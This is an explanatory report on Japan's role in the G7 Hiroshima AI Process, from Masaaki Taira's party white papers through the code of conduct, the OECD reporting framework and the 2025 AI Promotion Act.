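# Masaaki Taira, the Hiroshima AI Process and international AI governance

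## Taira's 2023 white paper and the start of the Hiroshima AI Process

The Hiroshima AI Process is an effort by the Group of Seven (G7), a group of large industrial democracies, to agree on common rules for advanced artificial intelligence. It began in May 2023, while Japan held the G7's yearly presidency, and by December the G7 had agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. That same spring, Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) issued an AI white paper, a set of policy recommendations with no official standing, that urged the government to use the presidency to take part in international rule-making on AI. Masaaki Taira, a member of the House of Representatives, chaired the team that wrote it. The party has since described the paper as the Big Bang of AI in Japan. Several other people and ministries have a claim to the idea for the G7 process,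 and the dates weaken the case that it came from the party.

Taira, born in Tokyo in 1967, ran his family's fruit and vegetable wholesale company before he entered parliament in 2005. His official profile, the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *TAIRA Masaaki*, lists him as a state minister responsible for IT policy under Shinzo Abe and later as digital minister in both of Shigeru Ishiba's cabinets. Wikipedia's *Masaaki Taira* dates his time as digital minister from 1 October 2024 to 21 October 2025. The official profile lists no government post for 2023, so Taira worked on the white paper as a party politician. T4I's *Masaaki Taira*, a speaker profile from spring 2026, names him as chair of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) subcommittee on AI and web3 (internet services that run on blockchains) and head of the party's cybersecurity headquarters. The subcommittee has continued the white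 paper series, most recently with the LDP's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026).

### How a party project team works

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) formed its AI project team on 3 February 2023 under the party's digital headquarters, with Taira as chair. An LDP project team is a working group inside the party with no legal power, and nothing it writes binds a ministry until the government adopts it. The full draft of the team's first report, *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023) ("AI White Paper"), has an appendix that describes how the team worked.

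It held seven hearings in seven weeks. At the first, officials from the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency, along with the lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe, described AI policy in Japan and abroad. Later guests included Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo; Hiroaki Kitano, head of Sony's computer science laboratory; and people from Microsoft's Japanese arm and the image-generation company Stability AI. A working group of four lawyers and a McKinsey consultant helped sort the issues and write the text. The draft of 30 March is stamped "strictly confidential".

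After the LDP's Policy Research Council approved the text, Taira posted on Twitter that the AI paper and a companion paper on web3 "are now LDP policies". On 9 May the two teams, both chaired by Taira, took their papers to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's office, according to a party news item that the blogger nishio reposted in translation in *AI web3 White Paper*.

Taira rates the influence of such papers highly. At a technology summit in May 2026, he said that project teams' recommendations become the government's growth strategy or basic policy two to three weeks later, the website Washinmura (2026) reported. He was telling investors and startups that reading party papers in April and May would give them a head start on those who wait for the official documents in June. He was partly making a sales pitch, but he has also received such proposals in government. As minister, he accepted the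 party's digital proposals for 2025 on 20 May that year, according to the Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025). His claim concerns Japan's own yearly strategy papers, which the cabinet controls, whereas a G7 text needs the consent of six other governments and the EU.

### The case for joining international rule-making

The team begins its international argument with Japan's reliance on soft law (guidelines and codes that carry no legal penalty). After a government innovation council adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in 2019, officials worked with industry on guidance and avoided binding legislation specific to AI. Existing statutes covered particular fields such as medicine and transport.

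The team thought other governments were moving away from that position. Since about 2019, the EU had been drafting a law to regulate AI uses according to four levels of risk. In the United States, members of both parties were working on bills about human rights and national security, and the US and the EU had begun to look for compatible laws. China already had binding rules in force.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the team thought that foundation models, large general-purpose systems like the one behind ChatGPT, had undermined the assumptions behind the 2019 approach. It expected people to use AI products across borders more and more, and the leading foundation models ran mainly on American and European platforms. If Japan's rules differed greatly from those of the countries that supplied the technology, its AI market would probably end up isolated. The team thought the risk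 of deliberately choosing a framework quite unlike the Western one would sooner or later outweigh the advantage. *The AI White Paper* (2023), the Liberal Democratic Party's English summary, says it was time to "reassess the distance" between Japanese regulations and those of Europe and the United States.

This was a forecast, and the team gave no example of a Japanese company that had lost business because of regulatory differences, nor any estimate of what isolation might cost. The forecast also depended on America and Europe converging on legislation, which they weren't doing, or at least not quickly. A year later, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024) ("AI White Paper 2024"), by the same team, described the EU as moving toward comprehensive law and the United States as relying on voluntary commitments and existing statutes. The point about cross-border products still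 holds, but there was no longer a single Western framework for Japan to differ from.

What the team recommended in 2023 was fairly cautious. It did not call for an AI law. It asked the government to study foreign rules and to examine three areas where measures, possibly including legislation, might prove necessary:

- **Human rights, health and safety.** The examples include crime, the exploitation of children or disabled people, intrusions on privacy, and state surveillance of the kind found in authoritarian countries.
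- **National security.** Here the team listed military uses, cyberattacks, leaks of data and technology abroad, disinformation, and AI products with hidden spying functions.
- **Democratic processes.** The worry was foreign interference in elections, deepfakes of politicians, and floods of machine-written comments on draft laws.

The G7 advice comes directly after, as one of thirty recommendations in the draft. It is that Japan should take part "actively and strategically" in discussions of international rules on the use of AI, through the G7 summit it was about to host and other forums. The English summary, unlike the Japanese, adds that Japan should work with other countries to establish global frameworks. Neither version contains a proposal for a new G7 process or a code of conduct.

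### From the draft to the summit

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spoke to the team about the uses of AI on 10 April. The draft of 30 March already contained the international argument, so that argument did not come from him. The final summary of 13 April, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), repeated the draft's risk areas and G7 advice almost word for word.

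The G7's digital ministers met at Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, at the end of that month and issued a declaration on 30 April. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023) ("On the Hiroshima AI Process"), the ministers agreed to set up G7 discussions on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, covering governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. They also endorsed an action plan on interoperability, which means arranging different national rules so that a company's work to meet one set counts towards another.

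Taira visited Kishida nine days later. On 20 May the G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, told their ministers to create the Hiroshima AI Process by the end of the year and suggested the same five themes. So the summit gave a name, a deadline and the leaders' authority to talks that the digital ministers had already agreed to hold.

The party published the white paper earlier in April, so whoever wrote the ministers' text could have read it. Both texts express concern that national rules might drift too far apart. But the G7 themes don't closely match the party's list of risks. Disinformation is on both lists, while military use, espionage and state surveillance, which take up a good part of the white paper's risk section, are missing from the G7 themes. Intellectual property, the second G7 theme, appears in the white paper only as a subject for domestic guidelines. Seven governments and the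 EU would also normally need more than two weeks to negotiate a declaration with ten paragraphs on AI and an annexed action plan, so officials likely had the agenda in hand before the party's final text came out.

### Briefings to Taira's team

The 2024 white paper lists the team's 33 meetings since April 2023, and the list shows the contact between party and government for the rest of that year. The communications ministry explained the AI passages of the ministers' declaration on 11 May, and four ministries reported on the summit on 25 May. The communications ministry returned on 18 July to outline the new process and its next steps, on 8 November to report on it after the leaders had welcomed the code of conduct, and on 7 December to present the results of the final ministers' meeting.

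In all five cases the information went from officials to the party. Most of the briefings came days after a decision. The July briefing was different because the negotiations still had months to run, so members could have pressed for changes. But the government had already taken up the subject. The AI Strategy Team, a group of officials from across the ministries, had Japan's stance towards the process on its agenda for 12 July, six days before the party meeting, according to its minutes, *第 9 回 AI 戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023).

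The agenda for 7 December gives some evidence to the contrary, since it lists the submission of a Liberal Democratic Party proposal next to the ministry's item on the Hiroshima process. But the entry is only a heading, and the proposal came too late to have much effect on that year's results. The ministers had settled the framework on 1 December, and the leaders had endorsed it on 6 December. The proposal may well be the "emergency" one that the team issued that month. The party connects that text with the founding of Japan's AI Safety Institute, the government's technical body for evaluating AI, and does not mention it as a contribution to the G7 rules.

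### The "Big Bang" claim

In its 2024 paper, the team called its first white paper the beginning of everything, "so to speak, the Big Bang" of Japan's AI. By the team's own assessment, the government had carried out most of the recommendations, including the new AI Strategy Council, spending on computing power and Kishida's proposal for the Hiroshima AI Process.

They have a decent case on domestic policy. In March 2023 the team had complained that the government had no plans to revise its national AI strategy that year, though it had done so every year since 2019. The team asked for a new strategy and a "command tower" to direct AI policy. On 11 May, two days after Taira handed over the paper, Kishida attended the first meeting of the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts. The council's first minutes, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), list eight expert members, three of whom had helped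 Taira's team. Matsuo, who chaired the council, and Kitano had spoken at the team's hearings, and the lawyer Jun Okada had been in the working group that helped draft the white paper. Two days is too short to assemble such a panel, so the handover itself can't have prompted it, but the published text and the shared advisers could have had some effect before then. The other explanation is that ChatGPT alarmed the party and the ministries at the same time, and both turned to the same few experts.

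The phrase "the beginning of everything" is harder to defend. In its first survey of the issues, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理（要旨）*, published later in May, the AI Strategy Council said it was keeping the existing strategy and principles, and named the 2019 principles among them. In slides for an industry conference, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications dates the start of its own AI rule-making to October 2016.

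Japan's international work on AI rules began even earlier. In 2016, when Japan also held the G7 presidency, Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister, used a ministers' meeting to propose international discussion of principles for AI development. As prime minister, she described the 2016 meeting and the launch of the Hiroshima process in 2023 as one continuous effort in a message to the Friends Group, the countries and regions that support the process (Takaichi, 2026, *広島 AI プロセス・フレンズグループ第２回対面会合 高市総理メッセージ*). The message leaves out the party's white paper. This account flatters Takaichi, but the 2016 proposal shows that Japan had already used a G7 presidency to raise AI rules seven years before Taira's team suggested doing so.

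Officials closer to the events gave other accounts. According to the minutes of the AI Strategy Council's meeting on 7 November 2023, *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨*, Hideki Murai, who led the government's AI strategy team, said that the process started from Japan's position as G7 chair. He also thanked the council's experts and said that the work had begun with their survey of the issues, but the survey can't have been the origin because it is dated 26 May, six days after the summit. At the same meeting Takaichi, then minister for science and technology policy, credited the communications and foreign ministries. Neither speaker mentioned Taira's team, though it was not at the meeting and politicians tend to thank those present. In *HAIP報告枠組みの全体概要と参加企業へのインタビュー結果報告* (2025), Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, who sat on the council, begins her timeline of the process with the Takasaki ministers' meeting.

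On this evidence, the white paper probably added some domestic political backing to a G7 plan that ministries were already preparing, and is unlikely to have been the plan's source. Outsiders cannot check what happened in private. A group of young advisers to the Liberal Democratic Party complained in the party's *デジタル社会推進本部の組織及び運営に関する提言* that its digital policy meetings keep speakers and their remarks secret, release hardly any papers and leave no visible record of what happens to the points raised. Officials from two government bodies briefed Taira's team on its first day, so the white paper's idea of using the G7 presidency could have come from the ministries.

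## The Hiroshima code of conduct and how companies report on it

The G7 finished the rules of the Hiroshima AI Process in two steps. On 30 October 2023 its leaders released eleven guiding principles for developers of advanced AI and a code of conduct that sets out what developers should do under each. The leaders of the G7 (2023) promised to review and update both texts. On 1 December the digital ministers endorsed a wider policy framework. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call it the first policy package on AI that the G7's leaders agreed on. It includes a version of the principles for everyone who develops, supplies or uses AI. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) explain in *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* that this version adds a twelfth principle, on responsible use. The code of conduct kept its eleven actions and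 still applies only to developers.

### What the code asks of a developer

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long and covers "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models and generative AI. It has no cutoff by size, computing power or ability, so each company decides for itself whether it makes such a system. Under the code, developers should match their efforts to the risks and should not build or release systems that would help terrorists, undermine democratic values or pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights. The G7 gave no criteria for judging when a risk is substantial, which limits what could be a strong prohibition.

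The first action, on testing, is the longest. Developers should test a system at several points, above all before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. They should fix what they find and keep records of their data and decisions. One method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The G7 listed the dangers to look for:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
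- offensive hacking
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, disinformation and breaches of privacy
- a chain reaction that could harm a whole city or community

Taira's 2023 white paper also listed cyberattacks and disinformation, but so many governments worried about both that the overlap is not evidence that the paper influenced the code. The code's action on testing sets no threshold at which a bad test result should stop a release. Testing should seek to ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", but the G7 did not explain that term, and the text does not specify how independent an outside tester must be.

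After release, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and keep records of reported incidents. The G7 suggested paying outsiders who find flaws. It did not define an incident or set a deadline for dealing with one.

Two of the code's actions concern what a company tells the public. For every significant new release, the company should publish a report on the system's abilities and limits, its safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming. It should also publish its policies for managing risk. The company decides which releases are significant and how much detail is enough.

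Under the code, developers should also share information with each other, governments, researchers and civil society. The code gives useful examples of what to share: dangerous capabilities, security risks and attempts to get around safeguards. But the G7 named no body to receive the information, and companies can cite its condition that reporting should protect intellectual property as a reason to withhold information.

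The security action is more concrete. Developers should store model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in a secure environment with limited access, and run a programme to detect insider threats. But the G7 did not specify how strong the protection should be, so a company could claim to follow the code even if its security could keep out a lone criminal but not a foreign intelligence service.

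The G7 wants companies to use watermarks or similar techniques that let people recognise AI-generated material. The mark should identify the model or service but need not identify the user. This applies "where technically feasible", and the code sets no standard for how reliable a mark should be.

The remaining actions cover research on risks, AI projects on problems such as climate and health, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. None sets a spending target. The G7 encouraged "appropriate safeguards" for copyright but did not address whether developers need permission to train on protected works.

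The code's loose wording probably made it easier for governments with different laws to agree within a few months. The G7 also meant the code as interim guidance while governments worked on more lasting rules, and left each country free to apply it in its own way.

### The reporting framework

The G7 promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring whether companies follow it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 gave this job to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does policy research for its mostly wealthy member countries. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

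The framework is open to organisations that develop, supply or use advanced AI, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. They must come from an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group that now works under the OECD), or a place that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, write Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, whose title uses the initials of the Hiroshima AI Process. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications matched the sections to the code's actions in a guide for Japanese companies in June 2026:

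| Section | What companies describe | Actions in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification | How they classify, test for and evaluate risks | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Risk management and security | How they reduce risks and protect data and models | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| 3. Transparency | What they publish about systems' abilities and limits | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| 4. Governance and incidents | Internal policies, staff training and incident records | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
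| 5. Content marking | How users can recognise AI and its output | 7, 10 |
| 6. Safety research | Research and investment to reduce risks | 1, 8 |
| 7. Human and global interests | Projects with social benefits and digital education | 9 |

An organisation has to answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and file again each year. The OECD publishes the answers in full after its staff check that the organisation is eligible, no answer is missing and the links work. The staff do not check whether the answers are true, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Being listed is not an endorsement or a certification that a company follows the code.

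The OECD may remove an organisation from the listing for giving false information or acting against its own report, which is the closest the process comes to a sanction. Nobody at the OECD assesses the substance of a report, so a journalist, a rival or an employee would be most likely to expose a false claim.

### Anthropic's report as an example

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its first report in April 2025 (Anthropic 2025). Bogen and colleagues counted ten pages in it, compared with 30 in OpenAI's and 60 in Microsoft's. The first question is how the organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks", and Anthropic answers only by referring the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of its Transparency Hub. The second is how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks over a system's life. Anthropic refers to other parts of the hub, on internal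 and external assessments and on monitoring after release.

A reader can follow these directions to see what Anthropic has chosen to publish. But the first answer does not itself define unreasonable risk, and the hub is a company website that Anthropic can change after filing. Anyone comparing one year's answer with the next would need an archived copy.

OpenAI answered the same question more fully in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It wrote that it tracks several categories of risk under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. It scores models on their capabilities and on the risk left after safeguards, and a "High" capability score means that a model needs safeguards. Readers can hold OpenAI to this by looking for the scores when a new model comes out. They still cannot tell from the answer whether OpenAI scored a model correctly,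 how hard the testers tried, or whether the safeguards work. To check these things, someone outside the company would need access to the model or the test records.

### Who reports, and how good the reports are

The first 19 reports went online in early May 2025. By late November, 24 organisations from eight countries had reported, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. On 30 November 2026 the OECD's list held 60 reports, 35 of them from that year. Many organisations had filed twice, so the reports came from about 44 organisations in 11 countries.

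OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed reports in both 2025 and 2026. No reports appeared from Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral or any Chinese company. Mistral was one of more than 50 organisations that pledged in May 2026 to report, according to the OECD (2026). By the end of November, fewer than half of them had reported that year. Amazon and SoftBank, which both reported in 2025, were among those that had not. At least nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had gone more than a year without filing again. This is grounds for removal from the listing, but their old reports were still online.

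France had the most reports in 2026, with ten, followed by Japan with eight. France held the G7 presidency that year, which suggests that recruitment by governments matters a lot. There is some evidence of this from Japan too. At an event in November 2025, Naohiro Furukawa of the AI company ABEJA said that an invitation from Arisa Ema was a key reason for taking part, according to Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency*.

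The early reports are hard to compare. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) described the practices in the first 20. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted wide differences between the reports and attributed these partly to the loose format. Bogen and colleagues looked at 24 reports and found that 13 organisations described the whole company, ten covered both company policy and particular models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as users of other companies' systems. Several marked multiple questions "not applicable".

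The range of organisations that report adds to the problem. The G7 wrote the code for developers of the most advanced AI systems, but a preparatory school in South Korea and RATP, the Paris transport operator, have also submitted reports. Such reports may help these organisations or their customers, but reveal little about how the largest developers handle dangerous capabilities.

The OECD tried to fix some of this with version 2.0 of the questionnaire, which it launched on 28 May 2026. Companies now tick boxes as well as write text, and they state whether they develop models, build applications or use other companies' products. They also answer new questions about AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports under the new version between June and September.

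The new form has already made some comparisons easier. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use agents. Twenty of those 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessments of the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. Readers can now see how many organisations don't claim to take a particular precaution, but it is as hard as before to check whether the others take it.

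### How the code reached Japanese companies

The Japanese government carried the process's ideas to companies through its AI Guidelines for Business. The communications and economy ministries published these non-binding guidelines on 19 April 2024, merging three older sets of guidance. They cover businesses that develop, provide or use AI, so they reach far more companies than the code does. According to the communications ministry, the guidelines take into account consistency with the Hiroshima process and the OECD's work. The ministries revised them in March 2025 and March 2026.

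In December 2023, the LDP AI project team urged the government to adopt the guidelines, and it backed them in 2024. The request left two ministries only four months to merge three documents, so officials were probably already working on them by then. The party's support may have helped the guidelines along, but it is unlikely to have prompted them.

The guidelines and the reporting framework are now linked. The ministry's 2026 guide lists the guidelines among the documents companies can refer to when explaining how they classify risks. Ema and colleagues write that the government also plans to align national guidelines with the Hiroshima framework under the AI Promotion Act, Japan's 2025 AI law. Ema has cautioned that filing a report does not by itself mean that a company complies with that law.

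Some companies took part with future rules in mind. Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC told the Tokyo College event that the framework would very likely match later Japanese policy, and that NEC wanted the framework to include industry's views from the design stage. This gives companies a reason to report even without a penalty, but only if they expect the government to adopt matching policy.

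### The Friends Group

Japan also sought support for the process outside the G7. Bogen and colleagues report that the Friends Group had 57 countries and one region by January 2026. A related Partners Community of 27 international organisations and companies helps member governments apply the rules and encourages developers to report.

The Friends Group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo in March 2026. It announced an Action Plan for 2026 at the closing ceremony on 16 March, according to the *Hiroshima AI Process* page of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that belongs to the Partners Community. In November 2025, Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the communications ministry, had said he hoped the meeting would introduce the reporting framework to more countries and open it to companies around the world.

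Companies in only 11 countries had reported by the end of November 2026, and Infosys of India was the only large company from outside the OECD's membership. A government can join the Friends Group without any company in the country filing a report, so the group's size measures diplomatic support but is a poor guide to what developers do.

### The argument over voluntary reporting

Critics can point out that companies choose whether to report, describe themselves, and risk little more than losing their place on a list. Meta and xAI, for example, have not reported. KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, used a generative AI model to help describe itself. In a contribution to Ema and colleagues' handbook, KDDI's Koichi Takagi wrote that the model drafted answers to the questions from public information within seconds, and staff then checked them. This was a sensible way to save work and avoid leaking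 secrets, but readers could already have found most of what is in a report built from public information.

Iida argues that reports under the framework give customers, markets and policymakers information about safety, which builds trust and brings in business, so more companies want to report. This depends on people reading the reports, but Bogen and colleagues, who surveyed 110 people and held interviews, found uncertainty about whom the reports are for. They think public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure thorough risk management, and they recommend stronger verification. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 reporting organisations, some of which objected to the idea of scoring or ranking the reports.

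There is better evidence that the exercise helps companies internally. Furukawa, who had handled AI governance alone at ABEJA since 2020, said that the questions exposed things he had overlooked. He also found some of the questions hard to interpret, including the one on "unreasonable risk". Companies with small governance teams, like his, are likely to benefit most. The leading developers already have long safety policies, and the public's main difficulty is finding out whether the companies follow them.

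Defenders can also say that a voluntary system is quick to revise. The OECD replaced its questionnaire within 16 months and added questions on agents, which would be fast for legislation. But the code's eleven actions are the same in the ministry's June 2026 guide as they were in October 2023, although the G7 called the code a "living document".

Another defence is that one report can save a company work under several sets of rules. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA found that 80 percent of the questions concern matters that the EU rules cover. Of those, 58 percent align strongly or partly with the EU requirements, or a little under half of all the questions. A company can therefore reuse much of its EU paperwork in a Hiroshima report. A Hiroshima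 report saves less work in meeting the EU rules, because taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework, as the OECD warns.

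## Japan between the European and American approaches to regulation

The Hiroshima code sets out the same eleven actions for developers in Europe, America and Japan, even though their governments regulate AI very differently. The European Union has a comprehensive AI law, while the United States has none. In 2024 Taira's team proposed something close to a middle course between them, with guidelines for most AI and binding rules for a few very powerful models. The law that Japan's parliament passed a year later has no penalties, and by 2026 the party was asking the government to consider adding some.

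### Who calls Japan a bridge

The bridge metaphor does not seem to be Taira's. A search for "bridge" and its Japanese equivalent, *hashiwatashi* (橋渡し), found no statement in which he uses either word. This is weak evidence, since many of a minister's public remarks are hard to search.

Outside observers come closer to the idea. In *Diverging paths to AI governance*, Callegari and Alaamer (2025), both of the World Economic Forum, present the Hiroshima process as "common ground" for countries whose approaches differ. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses the phrase "global nexus" in the subtitle of *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*. Both phrases are about Japan's diplomacy. A country can be good at bringing others together without having laws that fall halfway between theirs, a distinction the bridge metaphor blurs.

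At a press conference in January 2025, after the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, Taira stressed that Japan's policy differed from those of both the EU and the US, according to an AI-generated summary of the Digital Agency's *平大臣記者会見(令和7年1月24日)* (2025). He also expected America's turn towards deregulation to have little effect on Japan's framework.

### One code under different laws

The idea of Japan as a bridge depends on one sentence in the Hiroshima guiding principles, which allows countries and regions to implement the principles in their own ways. The G7 set out what companies should do and let each government decide whether to require it. The EU can pass a law, the US can rely on voluntary promises, and Japan can issue guidelines, while all of them support the same text, as can a government that does almost nothing at home.

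For companies, the practical benefit is supposed to be interoperability. In September 2023, University of Tokyo researchers told the Hiroshima negotiators that the word could mean either shared standards or a relationship between whole frameworks in which governments respect each other's rules. The G7 made more progress on the second.

Suppose a company in California trains a large general-purpose model and sells it in Europe and Japan. Before release, it pays outside testers to find out whether the model would help someone hack a power grid. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, so the company includes the test results in its EU documentation. It can also use them to answer several questions in a Hiroshima report. In June 2025 Hideto Kawasaki, a parliamentary vice-minister at the communications ministry, wrote that officials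 gathering information under Japan's new AI law should draw on the Hiroshima reports, to keep requirements consistent internationally and spare companies work. His remarks are in the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of the government's AI Strategy Council. If officials follow his advice, the company can test once and reuse most of the write-up for the EU, the Hiroshima report and the Japanese government.

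Interoperability saves a company testing and paperwork, but the company still has to satisfy each authority separately. The EU can fine companies up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, depending on the violation. The international law firm White & Case says that most AI rules in the US come from the states, and it expects companies' obligations to differ materially between jurisdictions. Japanese copyright and privacy law apply to the company whatever it has filed with the OECD. If European regulators decide that a model's safeguards against hacking are too weak, the company has to fix them for Europe, even if Japanese officials accepted the same evidence.

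At a May 2025 event, one speaker said that the EU was taking an active part in the Hiroshima process, but worried about how well the process would fit with the EU's AI Act because the parties might interpret the two differently (University of Tokyo, 2025).

### The 2024 proposal for binding rules

Taira's team warned in 2023 that Japan's market could become isolated if its rules differed too much from Western ones. In February 2024 five volunteers from its working group drafted a possible answer, a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI". Four were lawyers, including Jun Okada of the AI Strategy Council, and the fifth was Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University. They submitted the draft to the team as a private proposal, so it had less standing than a party white paper and far less than a government bill.

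The drafters wrote that the G7 had left each country to decide how to make companies follow the Hiroshima guidelines, so Japan had to decide whether "frontier" models, the most powerful generative systems, needed a law. They thought that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards such laws.

The drafters' evidence was strong for Europe, where negotiators had agreed on the outline of the AI Act in December 2023, but weaker for the United States. They acknowledged that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 bound only federal agencies and did not itself set duties or penalties for companies. They pointed instead to a January 2024 follow-up measure on cloud services for training powerful models.

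The draft covered developers of large foundation models. According to the law firm Atsumi & Sakai, in *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), it would have required them to share information about risks, set up internal governance systems and disclose information. All three duties have close counterparts in the Hiroshima code. The draft would in effect have made part of a voluntary code compulsory in Japan for a handful of companies, most of them probably American.

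The team's 2024 white paper took a similar position. It compared the EU's law, which the team saw as built around rights, with the looser American approach, and proposed guidelines for most AI and a minimum of hard law for models with extremely high risks. Of Japan's plans, this one came closest to bridging the two approaches, because it was close to American practice for ordinary AI and closer to the European approach for the most dangerous systems.

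The government, like the party, seemed to favor some binding regulation. In May 2024 the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team also recommended new rules for large foundation models, writes Hiroki Habuka in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*.

### The AI Promotion Act

The plan was abandoned that winter. On 4 February 2025 the Cabinet Office published an interim report by its AI policy study group. The group preferred to rely on existing sector-specific laws and voluntary action by companies. It did suggest a new law letting the government set strategy and collect information about serious incidents, but without legal sanctions. Habuka calls this a "marked departure from earlier proposals".

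Habuka gives several reasons. AI risks are complicated, and nobody is yet very good at assessing the safety of advanced models. Donald Trump had repealed Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, which reversed much of the American trend the drafters had relied on. The Liberal Democratic Party had also lost its majority in the October 2024 election, so an ambitious bill would have been hard to pass. Habuka does not say how much each reason mattered. The election and the American reversal would have weakened the case for the draft even if its substance had been sound.

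The study group also rejected the idea of regulating only large models and argued that any future rules should depend on a model's actual risks. A threshold based on size alone might have missed the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, which was small and cheap but performed well. This is a good argument against measuring size, but it leaves open whether some models are dangerous enough to need binding rules, however regulators identify them.

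Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Under Article 1, its purpose is to promote the research, development and use of AI to improve people's lives and grow the economy. The official outline on the government's Japanese Law Translation website starts from the problems that Japan lags behind in developing and using AI and that many citizens are worried about it.

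The Act set up a headquarters for AI strategy, chaired by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister. The government draws up guidelines under Article 13. The AI Strategy Council's *AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ 概要*, an overview of the interim report, had called for these to follow the Hiroshima process. The headquarters adopted them on 19 December 2025, and the cabinet approved a national AI plan four days later, according to the law firm Nishimura & Asahi. Article 16 covers investigations, guidance and advice. Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, said that when AI violates people's rights or interests, the state should investigate and, where necessary, guide or advise the businesses involved.

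The Liberal Democratic Party claims much of the credit for the Act. In the white paper of May 2026, Taira's subcommittee wrote that the volunteers' draft "became the foundation" of the Act. The claim has some basis. Okada worked on the draft and stayed on the council that oversaw the study group, so he could have carried ideas from one to the other. Both texts also draw on the Hiroshima process. But the study group had dropped the draft's central idea, binding duties for the developers of the most powerful models. The subcommittee partly acknowledges this in the same passage, where it asks the Cabinet Office to keep examining whether operators of AI that is especially important to society should have to report on their safety arrangements.

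There is less evidence that Taira contributed personally. On 26 December 2024 he attended a half-hour meeting of senior officials on the bill, as digital minister and adviser to the group. According to the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略推進関係省庁会議（第 1 回）議事要旨* (2024), Ishiba had put another minister, Minoru Kiuchi, in charge of the bill, and Taira spoke about the government's own use of AI. The minutes are brief, and he may well have said more at the meeting or in private, but they contain no sign that he argued for his team's hard law after joining the cabinet.

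### Whether Japan needs penalties

At the AI Strategy Council's meeting on 2 June 2025, days after the Act passed, a member whom the minutes do not name argued that the Act's lack of penalties was a strength. The member said that with new technology, many cases are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal, and authorities with strong powers have often hesitated to use them. Without the threat of punishment, the member argued, officials can raise a problem early and companies can discuss it without being defensive. The member wanted the government to use this freedom on problems that span several fields of law or fall into grey areas of existing law.

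This is plausible for companies that care about their reputation in Japan. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* similarly argues that outsiders have sometimes mistaken Japan's soft law for a "hands-off" policy, and that soft law works there because government and industry cooperate and companies answer to public opinion. The argument is weaker for a foreign developer with few staff or customers in Japan, which has much less to lose by ignoring an official.

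Copyright has been an early test. Rights holders became more worried about unauthorised use after a foreign company's video generator produced material resembling famous Japanese works. According to the Liberal Democratic Party, foreign companies have made some improvements in response to requests from the government or the party. So informal pressure can work, at least where a company has a public image to protect. The party evidently did not think this was enough, because it wants the Cabinet Office to ask such companies to report what they have done and what training data they use, and then to use its powers under the Act.

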